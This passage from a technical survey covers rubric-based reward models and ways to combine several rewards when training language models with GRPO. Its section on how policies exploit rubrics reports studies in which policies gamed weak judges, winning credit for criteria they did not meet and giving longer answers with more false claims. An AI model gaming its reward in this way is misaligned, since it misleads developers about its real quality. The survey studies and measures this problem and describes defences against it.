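| RUBRIC-ARROW without reinforcement learning | 79.0 | 51.4 | 44.9 |
| RUBRIC-ARROW | 80.7 | 50.9 | 49.3 |

The policy trained with RM-R1 has the highest AlpacaEval score before correction for length, but the correction lowers it by more than 10 points, apparently because the policy had learned to write long answers. The policy trained with RUBRIC-ARROW loses less than 2 points and has the highest corrected score. RIFL, another rubric-based judge, beat the version of RUBRIC-ARROW without reinforcement learning on the ranking tests, 71.7% to 69.3%, but its policy did worse on all three measures.

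In the same study, Jiang and colleagues had each reward model pick the best response from sets of increasing size on 100 prompts, and a stronger language model scored the picks. The picks of Skywork and Rubric-RM, a competing rubric-based model, got worse once the sets grew past eight responses. A larger set is more likely to contain a response that the reward model overrates. RUBRIC-ARROW's picks stayed close to the best available.

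### How policies exploit rubrics

Training a policy against a judge is a much more thorough search for responses the judge overrates than choosing among eight responses is. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the results of such training in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. A training judge decided which criteria each response met. This judge was GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and fairly weak model, in some runs and GPT-OSS-120B in others.

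Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of three stronger models from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, none of which took part in training. Every 25 steps, they calculated the exploitation rate, which is the share of criteria newly credited by the training judge that all three panel members rejected. The measure is cautious because it leaves out any criterion that even one panel member accepted.

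| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine / science | 83% / 76% | 92% / 92% |
| Exploitation rate, medicine | rises from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | rises from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the reward kept climbing while the panel's score levelled off. By the end, the policy had not really met most of the criteria the judge newly credited to it. Its score on HealthBench, a medical test with rubrics written by physicians, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge in the same way.

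Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 such errors. In 36% of them, the criterion asked for several things and the judge accepted a response that included only some, such as nausea when the criterion asked for nausea and dizziness. In 35%, the judge credited something the response only implied or left out, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of the specific claim. The strong judge made about a seventh as many errors, but in nearly the same proportions.

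The rubrics were incomplete, so even a perfect judge would not have solved the whole problem. The panel of three models compared the medical policy's responses from before and after training with the strong judge. It preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it could see the rubric, but preferred the original policy on 78.4% when it could not. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

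The rubrics gave 90.2% of their weight to things a response should contain and 8.6% to things it should avoid. This mistake is easy to make because someone writing a rubric for the question about ibuprofen can list the warnings that belong in the answer, but not every false statement that might appear beside them. The policy's answers became longer and made more claims, including more wrong ones. The share of criteria it met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for what to include and fell slightly for what to avoid. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this is a correlation and that they did not test other weights.

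HealthBench could not have detected this second problem. Under the strong judge, the policy's HealthBench score rose until the end of training, but three quarters of HealthBench's weight also goes to content. A test that uses rubrics can miss the same problems as the rubrics used in training.

### What limits the damage

The stronger judge helped with both problems. In assessments without a rubric, overall quality still fell, but by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science.

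Developers can also stop training in time if they know when to stop, and Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal for this that doesn't require a panel. They have the policy write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then compare the probabilities it assigns to those responses with and without the rubric. The two probabilities move closer together as the policy learns to do what the rubric asks. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score, whereas the training judge's reward peaked at or near the end of training. But the measure tracks how well a policy follows its rubric, so it cannot be expected to reveal that the rubric is incomplete.

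Other researchers change the rubrics. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), the method in *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at every step, so the policy never trains on quite the same rubric twice. RubricArmor repairs faulty rubrics before training starts. Dropping criteria makes any one of them harder to exploit but cannot add a missing one, whereas repairs or the updated rubrics of Rezaei and colleagues could. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) study such remedies under controlled conditions in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They plant known biases in a judge and observe when the policy begins to use them.

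None of this research tested CE-RM. Its judge can deduct points for faults outside the criteria, which might catch some false or irrelevant additions. It is unknown whether the judge would still work in a training run longer than 250 steps.

### What a cheap judge costs

Weak judges are popular because they are cheap to run. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked how small a judge can be. They gave Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters a response and one criterion, and obtained the verdict in three ways. In the first, the model wrote its verdict. In the second, they compared the model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No" as the next word. In the third, called a probe, they trained a simple classifier to predict the verdict from the model's internal activations, using GPT-4o's verdicts as labels.

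On science questions, agreement with GPT-4o depended more on the method than on size. The measure here is macro-F1, which gives equal importance to met and unmet criteria and equals 1 for perfect agreement:

| Judge size | Written verdict | "Yes" or "No" probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.413 | 0.433 | 0.793 |
| 1.7B | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 |
| 4B | 0.496 | 0.738 | 0.851 |
| 8B | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 |

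Small models seem to contain information they fail to express in words about whether a response meets a criterion. With a probe, going from 8 to 1.7 billion parameters lowers the score by only 0.029. But the probe is less reliable on unfamiliar responses. When two models from other families wrote the answers, the 1.7B probe's score fell to 0.741. A probe also produces no written assessment, so developers cannot read why a response lost points.

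Xie and colleagues then used the judges to train a 4-billion-parameter policy with GRPO. GPT-4o scored the results:

| Judge used in training | Policy's rubric score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.232 |
| 0.6B probe | 0.562 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.643 |
| 4B probe | 0.588 |
| 8B probe | 0.506 |
| 8B, written verdict | 0.594 |

The most accurate judge produced the worst policy. The researchers suggest that the larger probes gave many of the policy's responses near-maximum rewards, so the rewards within each group differed little. GRPO magnifies the remaining differences, even if they are noise. A benchmark that measures only whether each verdict is right would not detect this problem.

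Judging took 2.3 hours with the 1.7B probe and 25 hours with the 8B judge, which generated written verdicts. Total training time fell only from 11.2 to 8.9 hours, because judging runs in parallel and the policy still has to generate responses.

GPT-4o supplied the probes' labels and also graded the finished policies, which favours the probes over the judge that wrote out its verdicts. There is some independent evidence that the training worked. The policy trained with the 1.7B probe improved from 33.5% to 38.8% on difficult multiple-choice science questions. Members of the research team, who did not know which policy wrote each answer, also preferred it to the untrained policy in 72 of 100 cases, but they did not compare it with the policy trained with the 8B judge.

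A cheap judge's overall accuracy can also hide whether it tends to credit criteria wrongly or reject them wrongly. In Mahmoud and colleagues' tests on science questions, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 19.8% of criteria and wrongly rejected 4.4%. Qwen3-30B-A3B, also inexpensive, wrongly credited 31.0% and wrongly rejected 1.5%. Undeserved credit is the more dangerous error because it rewards the policy for repeating whatever earned the credit. GPT-OSS-20B, one-sixth the size of the strong training judge, wrongly credited only 5.7%, about the same as the larger model's 5.5%.

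## Combining several scores into one reward

Scalarisation merges a response's scores into the one number that GRPO needs. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, define it as a function Ψ that takes the reward vector r(x, y) of a response y to a prompt x and returns a single score:

s(x, y) = Ψ(r(x, y))

Training then raises the average of this score over prompts and responses. Most developers use a weighted sum, with weights that are at least zero and add up to 1:

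Ψ(r) = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + … + w_d r_d

With a weighted sum, developers get the same result whether they combine each response's scores and then average over responses, or average each objective's scores first and then combine the averages, as the formula in *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) shows. With other functions, the order can change which policy scores highest.

Scalarisation can happen in two places. A judge may score a response on several criteria and merge the scores into one. Developers may also merge separate rewards outside the judge, as Xu and colleagues do in their medical system. Many systems do both, so the outer weights apply to a score that already includes the judge's weighting. If clarity is both one of the judge's criteria and a separate reward, it counts twice.

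### Merging criteria inside the judge

The simplest method is a fixed weighted average, like the one in RUBRIC-ARROW. Mahmoud and colleagues give a version that also allows negative weights, which mark faults:

R = (weights of the good points present + sizes of the weights of the faults avoided) / (sum of the sizes of all weights)

Take the question about ibuprofen again, with a weight of 3 for a correct answer, 2 for a warning about stomach ulcers and −1 for recommending too high a dose:

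| | Correct (3) | Ulcer warning (2) | Dose too high (−1) | Weighted average | With a mandatory rule on the dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | yes | no | no | (3 + 0 + 1) / 6 = 4/6 | 4/6 |
| Answer B | yes | yes | yes | (3 + 2 + 0) / 6 = 5/6 | 0 |

The weighted average gives the answer with the dangerous dose a higher score. A mandatory rule that cancels the whole reward if the dose is too high reverses the order.

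A larger penalty would also put A first, as long as it exceeds 2, the weight of the ulcer warning. But with a longer rubric, a response has more ways to make up for a wrong dose. To rule that out, the penalty has to be larger than the sum of the positive weights, which is 5 here. With a penalty of 6, an answer with the wrong dose can score at most 5/11, and an answer without that error scores at least 6/11.

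In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use mandatory criteria to train a model that answers questions about images. They label each criterion as essential or additional and start from a weighted sum. The reward drops to zero if the response fails one essential criterion, only partly meets two of them, gets stuck in a repetition loop or mixes languages. Their policies averaged 0.8 to 1.7 points higher across 15 benchmarks than policies rewarded only for the final answer. The detailed criteria may account for much of that gain, so it is weak evidence for the mandatory rule.

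Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V-Rubrics*, also work with images and label some criteria as pitfalls. A confirmed pitfall cancels the credit for the rest of the rubric and for the final answer. They divide only by the positive weights, so answer A would score 3/5 instead of 4/6.

A judge's mistakes do more harm when a criterion is mandatory. In Mahmoud and colleagues' tests on medical questions, GPT-4o-mini wrongly rejected 6.8% of criteria. At that rate, if errors were independent, a response that met all five mandatory criteria in a rubric would lose its entire reward about 30% of the time. Cancelling the reward can also remove the training signal, because if every response in a group recommends too high a dose, they all score zero. ReVeR's scoring avoids this by ranking hard rules above everything else without cancelling the rest.

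CE-RM's judge scores each criterion, then assigns the overall score without a formula. It could give answer B a 2 out of 10 because of the dose, even if nobody had made the dose mandatory or listed it as a criterion.

The drawback of this flexibility is that the judge's weights are unknown and may differ between responses. CE-RM's training rewards only the overall score, so it does not directly keep the criterion scores accurate or consistent with that score. Developers could estimate the implicit weights by fitting a weighted sum to many of the judge's assessments, but Hu and colleagues do not report doing so. None of their ablations replaces the overall score with a fixed average, so it is unclear which of the two would train a better policy.

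### The Pareto front

When scores are combined outside the judge, the usual question is which trade-offs a weighted sum can reach. One outcome dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of attainable outcomes that no other attainable outcome dominates. Moving from one point on the front to another always makes at least one objective worse.

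Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, state that fixed weights provably miss part of the front when it is not convex, meaning it has a dent. They conclude that the weights should change during training. Their explanation is geometric. With two objectives, maximising a weighted sum is like sliding a straight ruler across a plot of the outcomes, from the best corner inwards, until it touches a point. The weights set the ruler's angle, but it cannot touch a point inside a dent at any angle.

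Suppose a policy can answer the ibuprofen question in three ways. It can copy out the whole package leaflet, write a single line, or write a summary:

| Response | Completeness | Readability | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaflet | 1 | 0 | w |
| One line | 0 | 1 | 1 − w |
| Summary | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Here w is the weight on completeness. No response dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front. But either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so the summary never has the highest weighted sum, and the claim is correct for these three responses.

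However, a policy can give different responses to the same prompt. If it writes the leaflet half the time and the single line the other half, it averages 0.5 on each objective. That beats the summary's 0.45 on each, so the summary is not on the front of average rewards.

Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) prove this more generally in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, by showing that the set of attainable average rewards is convex, even for tasks with many steps, as long as policies may choose at random. Every point on the front is therefore optimal for some set of weights. For a single prompt, the set is convex because mixing two policies gives another policy, whose average rewards lie on the straight line between those of the original two.

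A point can be optimal for some weights and still be hard to reach. At w = 0.5, the leaflet, the single line and every mixture of the two score 0.5, so training could end at any of them. At w = 0.51, the leaflet alone is best. Lu, Herman and Yu attribute much of the poor performance of weighted sums in practice to this jump. Nearly all weights select an extreme, and most reinforcement learning algorithms favour policies that always make the same choice.

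To fix this, they add a bonus for randomness, measured by the entropy of the policy's choices. If the policy chooses between the leaflet and the single line with a bonus strength of 0.1, it writes the leaflet 50% of the time at w = 0.5, 55% at w = 0.51 and 88% at w = 0.6, so a small change in the weights has only a small effect. On four simulated robots, their algorithm earned more reward than earlier methods based on weighted sums. In one of these tasks, a bonus strength of 0.8 lowered final performance.

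The penalty that keeps a language model close to its reference model has a similar effect. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write each of the three responses, the weights are equal, and the penalty strength is 0.1. The best policy then writes the leaflet 38% of the time, the single line 38%, and the summary 23%. With a penalty strength of 0.01, the summary's share falls to 0.3%.

### Who wants an average of extremes?

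Each user receives a single response, not the average. With the even mixture, half of them get a leaflet they can't read, and the other half get a line that leaves out everything important. A policy that always writes the summary gives everyone a usable answer and lowers each average by only 0.05.

Whether the mixture is acceptable depends on the objective. If developers want short responses to save computation, only the average length matters, so some responses can be long. But a model with a good average safety score can still give terrible individual responses.

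A weighted sum cannot favor the summary, but other functions can. If each response's reward is the lower of its two scores, the leaflet and the single line get 0 and the summary gets 0.45. But if developers first average each objective across responses and then take the lower average, the mixture gets 0.5 and again beats the summary. To avoid extremes, they have to combine each response's scores before averaging across responses.

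*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) argues against weighted sums using a toy problem that raises the same issue. The policy reads a number x and picks a number y between 0 and 1. In one version, the rewards are (x + y)² and log((1 + x) / (1 + y)). If x is 0, always picking y = 0.5 gives rewards of 0.25 and −0.41. No weighted sum selects this choice, but picking 0 and 1 equally often gives average rewards of 0.50 and −0.35, which are both better. The example is therefore a good argument against weighted sums only if each individual choice matters, not just the average.

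In the other version, the rewards are e^x + √y − y and −sin x − y². The front has no dent, so exactly maximising the weighted sum under different weights would reach all of it. Agnihotri and colleagues still found that policies trained on weighted combinations missed large parts of the front in both versions. In the version without a dent, the cause must be something other than the front's shape, perhaps the training method or too few weights.

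### Limited models and local optimisation

The convexity proof assumes that the policy can assign any probability to any response, separately for each prompt. A real language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training it to be brief about ibuprofen may also make it brief about contract law. The Pareto front of the outcomes that one network can reach may therefore have non-convex parts.

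Lu, Wang and colleagues argue that this makes fixed weights especially unsuitable for language models, because the objectives depend on the parameters in a complicated, non-convex way. That makes dents possible but does not prove they exist, since a complicated function can still produce a simple set of outcomes. Developers could also fill a dent by training two models and choosing one at random for each request, but this again gives an average of extremes and requires running both models.

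The training method is a more practical limit. Gradient training improves a policy in small steps and can stop at a point that is only locally good. He and Maghsudi (2025), in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, define a Pareto stationary point as one where some weighted average of the objectives' gradients is zero:

c_1 ∇L_1 + c_2 ∇L_2 + … + c_N ∇L_N = 0, with c_i ≥ 0 and a total of 1

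To a first approximation, no small step from such a point improves every objective. Every point on the front meets this condition if the objectives are smooth, but points far below the front can too, just as a hiker on top of a small hill must go down before climbing higher.

He and Maghsudi prove that their method, PAMA, converges to a stationary point. When Lu, Wang and colleagues implemented PAMA for mathematics problems, it averaged 36% accuracy with responses of 1,936 tokens. GRPO with equal fixed weights reached 83% accuracy with responses of 687 tokens, and its responses were clearer. Their version of PAMA may have differed from the original, whose code was not public. Even so, a proof that training reaches a stationary point is a weak guarantee of quality.

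Results from Lu and Jiang also suggest that the shape of the front isn't the main problem. They trained small models to be accurate, concise and clear on mathematics problems. With a weighted sum, Qwen2.5-1.5B ended at 36% accuracy, compared with 54% when they trained it for accuracy alone. Most of the other methods they tried also lost accuracy on this model, while on Qwen3-1.7B most of them improved all three objectives. They trained both models on the same problems and rewards, so an ideal policy would have had the same options in both cases, and the difference has to come from the models and how they learn.

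### Improving the worst shortfall

Tchebycheff scalarisation replaces the sum with the worst case. Developers choose an ideal score z_i for each objective, and the reward is

Ψ(r) = −max_i w_i (z_i − r_i)

This is the largest weighted shortfall from the ideal, negated so that higher is better. With an ideal of 1 and a weight of 0.5 for each objective, the leaflet and the single line both score −0.5, because each falls a full point short on one objective. The summary scores highest, at −0.275.

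According to *GaussianPSL* (2025), every outcome on the Pareto front, including its non-convex parts, is optimal for some Tchebycheff weights, but nobody knows in advance which weights lead to which outcome. *Diffusion Tree Sampling for Inference Time Adaptation of Crystal Generative Models* (2026) describes a family of formulas with the Tchebycheff method at one end and the weighted sum at the other.

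The plain version ignores everything except the worst shortfall. A response that scores 0.45 on completeness and 0.9 on readability gets the same −0.275 as the summary, although it is clearly better. A smooth version counts the other shortfalls as well. In the form used by *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026), it is

Ψ(r) = −μ log Σ_i exp(w_i (z_i − r_i) / μ)

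When μ is close to 0, this behaves like the plain version. When μ is large, it ranks responses almost like a weighted sum:

| μ | Leaflet or single line | Summary | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.501 | −0.344 | summary |
| 1 | −0.974 | −0.968 | summary, barely |
| 10 | −7.185 | −7.206 | leaflet or single line |

μ sets how much a high score on one objective can make up for a low score on another. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for policies that balance several objectives, found the smooth version the most robust on strongly non-convex Pareto fronts.

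Both versions need an ideal score. *GraphAllocBench* has to estimate it during training, because nobody knows beforehand how well a policy can do. Developers whose judge scores from 0 to 10 can use 10 as the ideal, but this can skew the reward if the judge scores some criteria more strictly than others. Suppose it often gives a 10 for grammar and never more than a 6 for originality. With equal weights, originality will have the largest shortfall in every response that scores above 6 for grammar, and the plain version will reward only originality until the shortfall in grammar is as large.

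The method also has the limits of gradient training. In *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Hairi, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove how much data a Tchebycheff algorithm needs, but only to get close to a Pareto stationary point. The amount depends on the smallest weight.

### Floors instead of weights

Weights are hard to choose because few people can say what they mean. Agnihotri and colleagues ask what "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" would imply. A floor is often easier to state: make the responses as helpful as possible, but keep the average safety score above b. To train with a floor, developers add a multiplier λ and maximise

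average helpfulness + λ × (average safety − b)

The training procedure adjusts λ, which acts as a weight on safety. The weight rises when safety is below the floor, so that safety counts for more, and falls when safety is above the floor, though never below zero.

Safe RLHF, which researchers at Peking University published in 2023, was an early use of this method for language models. People judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and the researchers trained a model of each. They then trained the policy to be as helpful as possible within a limit on average harm, using a multiplier to enforce the limit.

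The multiplier can be unstable. Agnihotri (2025) notes in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* that such methods often meet their constraints only loosely or oscillate. To see why, suppose the developers in the ibuprofen example maximise completeness with a floor of 0.4 on average readability. While λ is below 1, the policy writes only leaflets, so readability is 0 and λ keeps rising. Once λ passes 1, the policy switches to single lines, so readability jumps to 1 and λ falls again. The best policy that meets the floor writes 60% leaflets and 40% single lines, but this mixture is optimal for the combined reward only when λ is exactly 1. As with weighted sums, a penalty for drifting from the reference model smooths the switch.

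MOPO, the method that Agnihotri and colleagues propose, includes such a penalty. It also works directly with preferences instead of scores. For each objective, it uses the probability that people would prefer the policy's response to one from a comparison policy. It maximises this probability for the main objective and sets floors for the others. For a given λ, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

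reference probability × exp((p + λq) / τ)

where p and q are the response's chances of being preferred on the main and the secondary objective, and τ is the strength of the penalty. This is the same policy that a weighted sum would give with weights of 1 and λ. MOPO therefore doesn't reach trade-offs that a weighted sum with this penalty would miss. It lets developers specify a result instead of a weight.

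Preference probabilities also suit floors better than scores from a judge such as CE-RM. The level of those scores can vary between prompts, so a floor of 7 could be strict on one prompt and lenient on another. A floor of 50% against a fixed comparison policy always means doing at least as well as that policy. But MOPO estimates these probabilities from limited data, and an estimate that is too high could make a policy appear to meet a floor it misses, so MOPO applies each floor to a deliberately low estimate. Agnihotri and colleagues report that models with several billion parameters trained with MOPO outperformed the alternatives they tested.

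Developers still have to choose the floors well, because a floor that is too low has no effect and no policy can meet one that is too high. The floors in Safe RLHF and MOPO also apply to averages across responses, so the policy in the ibuprofen example meets its readability floor even though 60% of its responses score zero. If no response may recommend a dangerous dose, developers need a mandatory criterion that applies to each response.

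Lu and Jiang compared these methods with a weighted sum on the same mathematics problems, mostly in single runs. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, smooth Tchebycheff and the multiplier method ended at about 44% accuracy, compared with 36% for the weighted sum, but both had fallen at least 10 points from their peak. Lu and Jiang's own method, which adjusts the weights during training, reached 42%, and the other two methods' responses were three to four times as long as its responses. On Qwen3-1.7B, smooth Tchebycheff and the multiplier method improved accuracy, conciseness and clarity together, while the weighted sum lost 20 points of accuracy from its peak as its responses became shorter.

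## Normalising rewards and adjusting weights during training

Developers who give accuracy a weight of 0.8 and brevity a weight of 0.2 might expect accuracy to matter four times as much. With GRPO it can matter less than brevity, because a reward's influence also depends on how much its scores vary within a group. Suppose a policy writes four answers to the ibuprofen question:

| Answer | Accuracy | Brevity | Weighted sum | GRPO advantage | Advantage if each reward is normalised first |
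|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 | −0.45 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 1.34 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.66 | −1.34 | −1.0 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.45 | −0.6 |

A is more accurate than D, yet GRPO makes A less probable and D more probable. The accuracy scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 and the brevity scores one of 0.4. Multiplied by the weights, that gives 0.04 and 0.08, so brevity has twice the influence of accuracy. In general, GRPO's advantage for a weighted sum is

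advantage = Σ_k (w_k σ_k / σ_total) × A_k

where σ_k is the standard deviation of reward k within the group, σ_total is that of the weighted sum, and A_k is the advantage the response would get if reward k were the only one. The weight that acts is w_k σ_k, not w_k. If every answer in the group gets the same accuracy score, accuracy has no influence at all, whatever its weight.

*Decomposer* (2026), a study of models that turn music into programs, points out that rewards with high variance can dominate a plain sum. This can happen when rewards are on different scales. For example, a common set-up for teaching models to call software tools scores correctness from −3 to 3 and format as 0 or 1, so correctness has six times the range of format before any weights are chosen.

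Correlations between rewards also change the effect of their weights. If clear answers tend to be short, rewarding brevity also raises clarity, which then improves more than its own weight would produce. But if accurate answers tend to be long, the brevity reward works against accuracy.

### Normalising each reward first

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reverses the order of the two steps. It computes a group-relative advantage for each reward separately, then takes the weighted sum of these advantages. Finally, it normalises the sums across the whole batch of prompts, which keeps the updates from growing as developers add rewards. The last column of the table shows the weighted sums before this normalisation. A now has a positive advantage and D a negative one, as weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would suggest.

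Which result is better depends on what the scores mean. The weights set how much brevity makes up for a given loss of accuracy, measured in points in a weighted sum and in standard deviations in GDPO. If 0.1 points of accuracy is a trivial difference and 0.8 points of brevity a large one, GRPO's preference for D is reasonable. But when the scores come from judges trained on pairs, their spacing is largely arbitrary, so a trade-off measured in points means little and GDPO's result is easier to justify.

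Liu and colleagues mainly argue that GRPO throws information away. Take two responses and two rewards, each 0 or 1. In one group the totals are 0 and 1, because the better response earned one reward. In another they are 0 and 2, because it earned both. GRPO gives advantages of −1 and 1 in both cases. GDPO gives −1 and 1 in the first and −2 and 2 in the second, so the response that earned both rewards gets twice the push. (The figures in Liu and colleagues are 0.71 and 1.41, because they use a slightly different formula for the standard deviation.)

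One of Liu and colleagues' other examples doesn't work. In it, three responses each have a total reward of 1. The first two earned only the first reward, and the third earned only the second. GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero, and they write that GDPO would not. But because each response earned exactly one of the two rewards, its two normalised advantages are exact opposites. With equal weights they cancel, so GDPO also gives zero.

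GDPO gives a rarer success a larger advantage than a common one. In a group of 16 responses, suppose one is correct but badly formatted, and eight others are wrong but well formatted. With equal weights, GRPO gives all nine the same advantage. GDPO gives the correct one 3.87 for correctness and −1 for format, or 2.87 in total, and the well-formatted ones only about 0.74 each. It also penalises rare failures more heavily. If 15 of 16 responses pass the format check, the remaining one gets −3.87 for format, even if the checker failed it by mistake.

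In tool-calling tests with Qwen2.5-1.5B, averaged over five training runs, GDPO reached 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct format, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. When Liu and colleagues ran GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, accuracy was 29.3%, but the model never learned the format. This is probably because the division scales up differences in format between responses that tie on correctness. Without it, those differences stay small relative to the correctness reward, which spans six points.

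### When changing a weight changes little

Even with normalised rewards, changing a weight may not have the effect developers expect. Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. To favour correctness, they lowered the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75 and then 0.5, but the share of overlong responses on AIME problems moved by at most 1.3 percentage points. It rose clearly only when they lowered the weight to 0.25.

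They attribute this to difficulty, since a model can learn to stop early much sooner than it can learn harder mathematics. GRPO's normalisation may also contribute. If all the responses to a hard problem are wrong, length is the only reward that varies, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels its weight. A short wrong answer then gets the same advantage whether length has a weight of 1 or 0.25.

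Giving the length reward only to responses with correct answers worked better than lowering its weight. With this condition, GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while overlong responses rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Before training, 85.6% of responses were too long. Lowering the weight on length also had a steadier effect with the condition in place. The condition resembles the mandatory criteria described earlier, except that a wrong answer loses only its credit for length.

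### The covariance law

Lu and Jiang give a formula for how each objective changes when a policy trains on a combined score s. They start from an idealised update that multiplies the probability of every response y by exp(η s(y)), where η is the step size, and rescales the results to add up to 1. For a small step, exp(ηs) is about 1 + ηs, so

new probability of y ≈ p(y) × (1 + η × (s(y) − E[s]))

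where E[s] is the average score under the current policy. Responses with above-average scores gain probability and the rest lose it. Averaging reward m over the new probabilities gives

new average of r_m ≈ old average of r_m + η × Cov(r_m, s)

To first order, an objective improves if its reward r_m covaries positively with the combined score, meaning that responses with a high combined score also tend to have a high r_m. It gets worse if the covariance is negative.

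For a weighted sum, the covariance splits into parts:

Cov(r_m, s) = w_m × Var(r_m) + Σ_{j≠m} w_j × Cov(r_m, r_j)

The first part is never negative, so an objective can decline only if it conflicts with the others strongly enough to outweigh its own variance. In the table above, accuracy and brevity are uncorrelated, and their covariances with the weighted sum are 0.002 and 0.032. Both would improve, but brevity would improve 16 times as fast.

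Lu and Jiang illustrate a decline with a policy that can give only two responses, one good and one bad for a particular objective. If p is the probability of the bad one, then

Cov(r_m, s) = p(1 − p) × (r_good − r_bad) × (s_good − s_bad)

The careful ibuprofen answer described earlier scores 0.9 for accuracy and the short one 0.6. Under a plain average of the three qualities, however, the short answer scores higher, 0.77 to 0.60. If the policy initially gives each answer half the time, the covariance between accuracy and the average score is 0.25 × 0.3 × (−0.17), or about −0.0125. With η = 1, average accuracy falls by about that much in the first step. After ten steps, the policy gives the short answer 84% of the time, and average accuracy has dropped from 0.75 to 0.65.

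The factor p(1 − p) shrinks towards zero as the policy settles on the short answer. A covariance near zero can therefore mean either that the score on an objective is nearly perfect or that it has already collapsed.

### Interference under nine algorithms

Cross-objective interference occurs when a combined reward improves some objectives while others get worse. Lu and Jiang count a case as interference when one objective falls from its peak by more than the noise and by more than 15% of its range, while another improves. Their comparison on mathematics problems, mentioned earlier, used MATH-500 and covered nine algorithms. Five combine rewards: the weighted sum, smooth Tchebycheff, the multiplier method, PAMA and dynamic reward weighting. The other four (MGDA, GradNorm, Nash-MTL and FAMO) compute a gradient for each objective and combine the gradients.

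On the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model, accuracy fell 42 points from its peak under MGDA and at least 10 points under every other algorithm except PAMA, under which the model never learned the task. On Qwen3-1.7B, only the weighted sum caused interference, though the model again failed to learn under PAMA. Larger models from the two families differed in a similar way. With dynamic reward weighting, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 67% to 51% accuracy, while Qwen3-8B rose from 31% to 80%.

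Training on several objectives caused most of the decline in accuracy. When Lu and Jiang trained Qwen2.5-1.5B for accuracy alone, accuracy fell 6 points from its peak, compared with 14 under the weighted sum. Conflict between objectives usually shows up as gradients that point in opposite directions, but these gradients rarely did.

The covariance law doesn't explain this decline either. On MATH-500, accuracy fell even though it covaried negatively with the combined score on fewer than 1% of training prompts. The law fits somewhat better on IFEval, where the helpfulness reward had a negative covariance on 42% of prompts and ended slightly below its starting value. However, that reward only counts words, up to 150. The law describes one small step in which each prompt's probabilities change separately, whereas real training makes hundreds of successive updates to parameters that all prompts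 share.

Some of the interference may come from the conciseness reward rather than from combining rewards in general. A response earns this reward by being shorter than the average of all responses so far in training, so the target keeps falling as the policy shortens its answers. Trained on this reward alone, Qwen2.5-1.5B ended with responses of two tokens. Under the weighted sum, its responses shrank from 989 tokens to 113, which leaves little room to work out a hard problem. With a fixed limit, such as the 4,000 tokens in the GDPO experiments, responses already under the limit gain nothing by getting shorter.

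Lu and Jiang attribute the difference between models to training stalling, which can happen if a model initially gives the best response too little probability or if the updates for different tokens cancel out. They prove that training would not stall under certain conditions, but the quantities in those conditions take too much compute to calculate for current models, so nobody has checked whether Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 differ in this way.

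### Raising the weight of a weak objective

Their remedy, COVER, monitors a covariance for each objective and raises its weight when the covariance is too low. It works in four steps:

1. For each prompt, compute the covariance between the objective's reward and how strongly the update pushes each response.
2. Average this over the batch, and smooth it over recent batches.
3. If the smoothed value is below a target, increase the objective's weight in proportion to the shortfall.
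4. Otherwise leave the weight alone. COVER never lowers a weight directly, though an objective's share shrinks when another weight rises.

The results on Qwen2.5-1.5B depend heavily on the target for accuracy. These are averages over three runs:

| Target | Final share of weight on accuracy | Final accuracy | Conciseness | Response length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (weighted sum) | 33% | 0.358 | 0.959 | 116 tokens |
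| 0.15 | 38% | 0.351 | 0.979 | 106 tokens |
| 0.20 | 46% | 0.389 | 0.946 | 118 tokens |
| 0.40 | 74% | 0.435 | 0.859 | 189 tokens |

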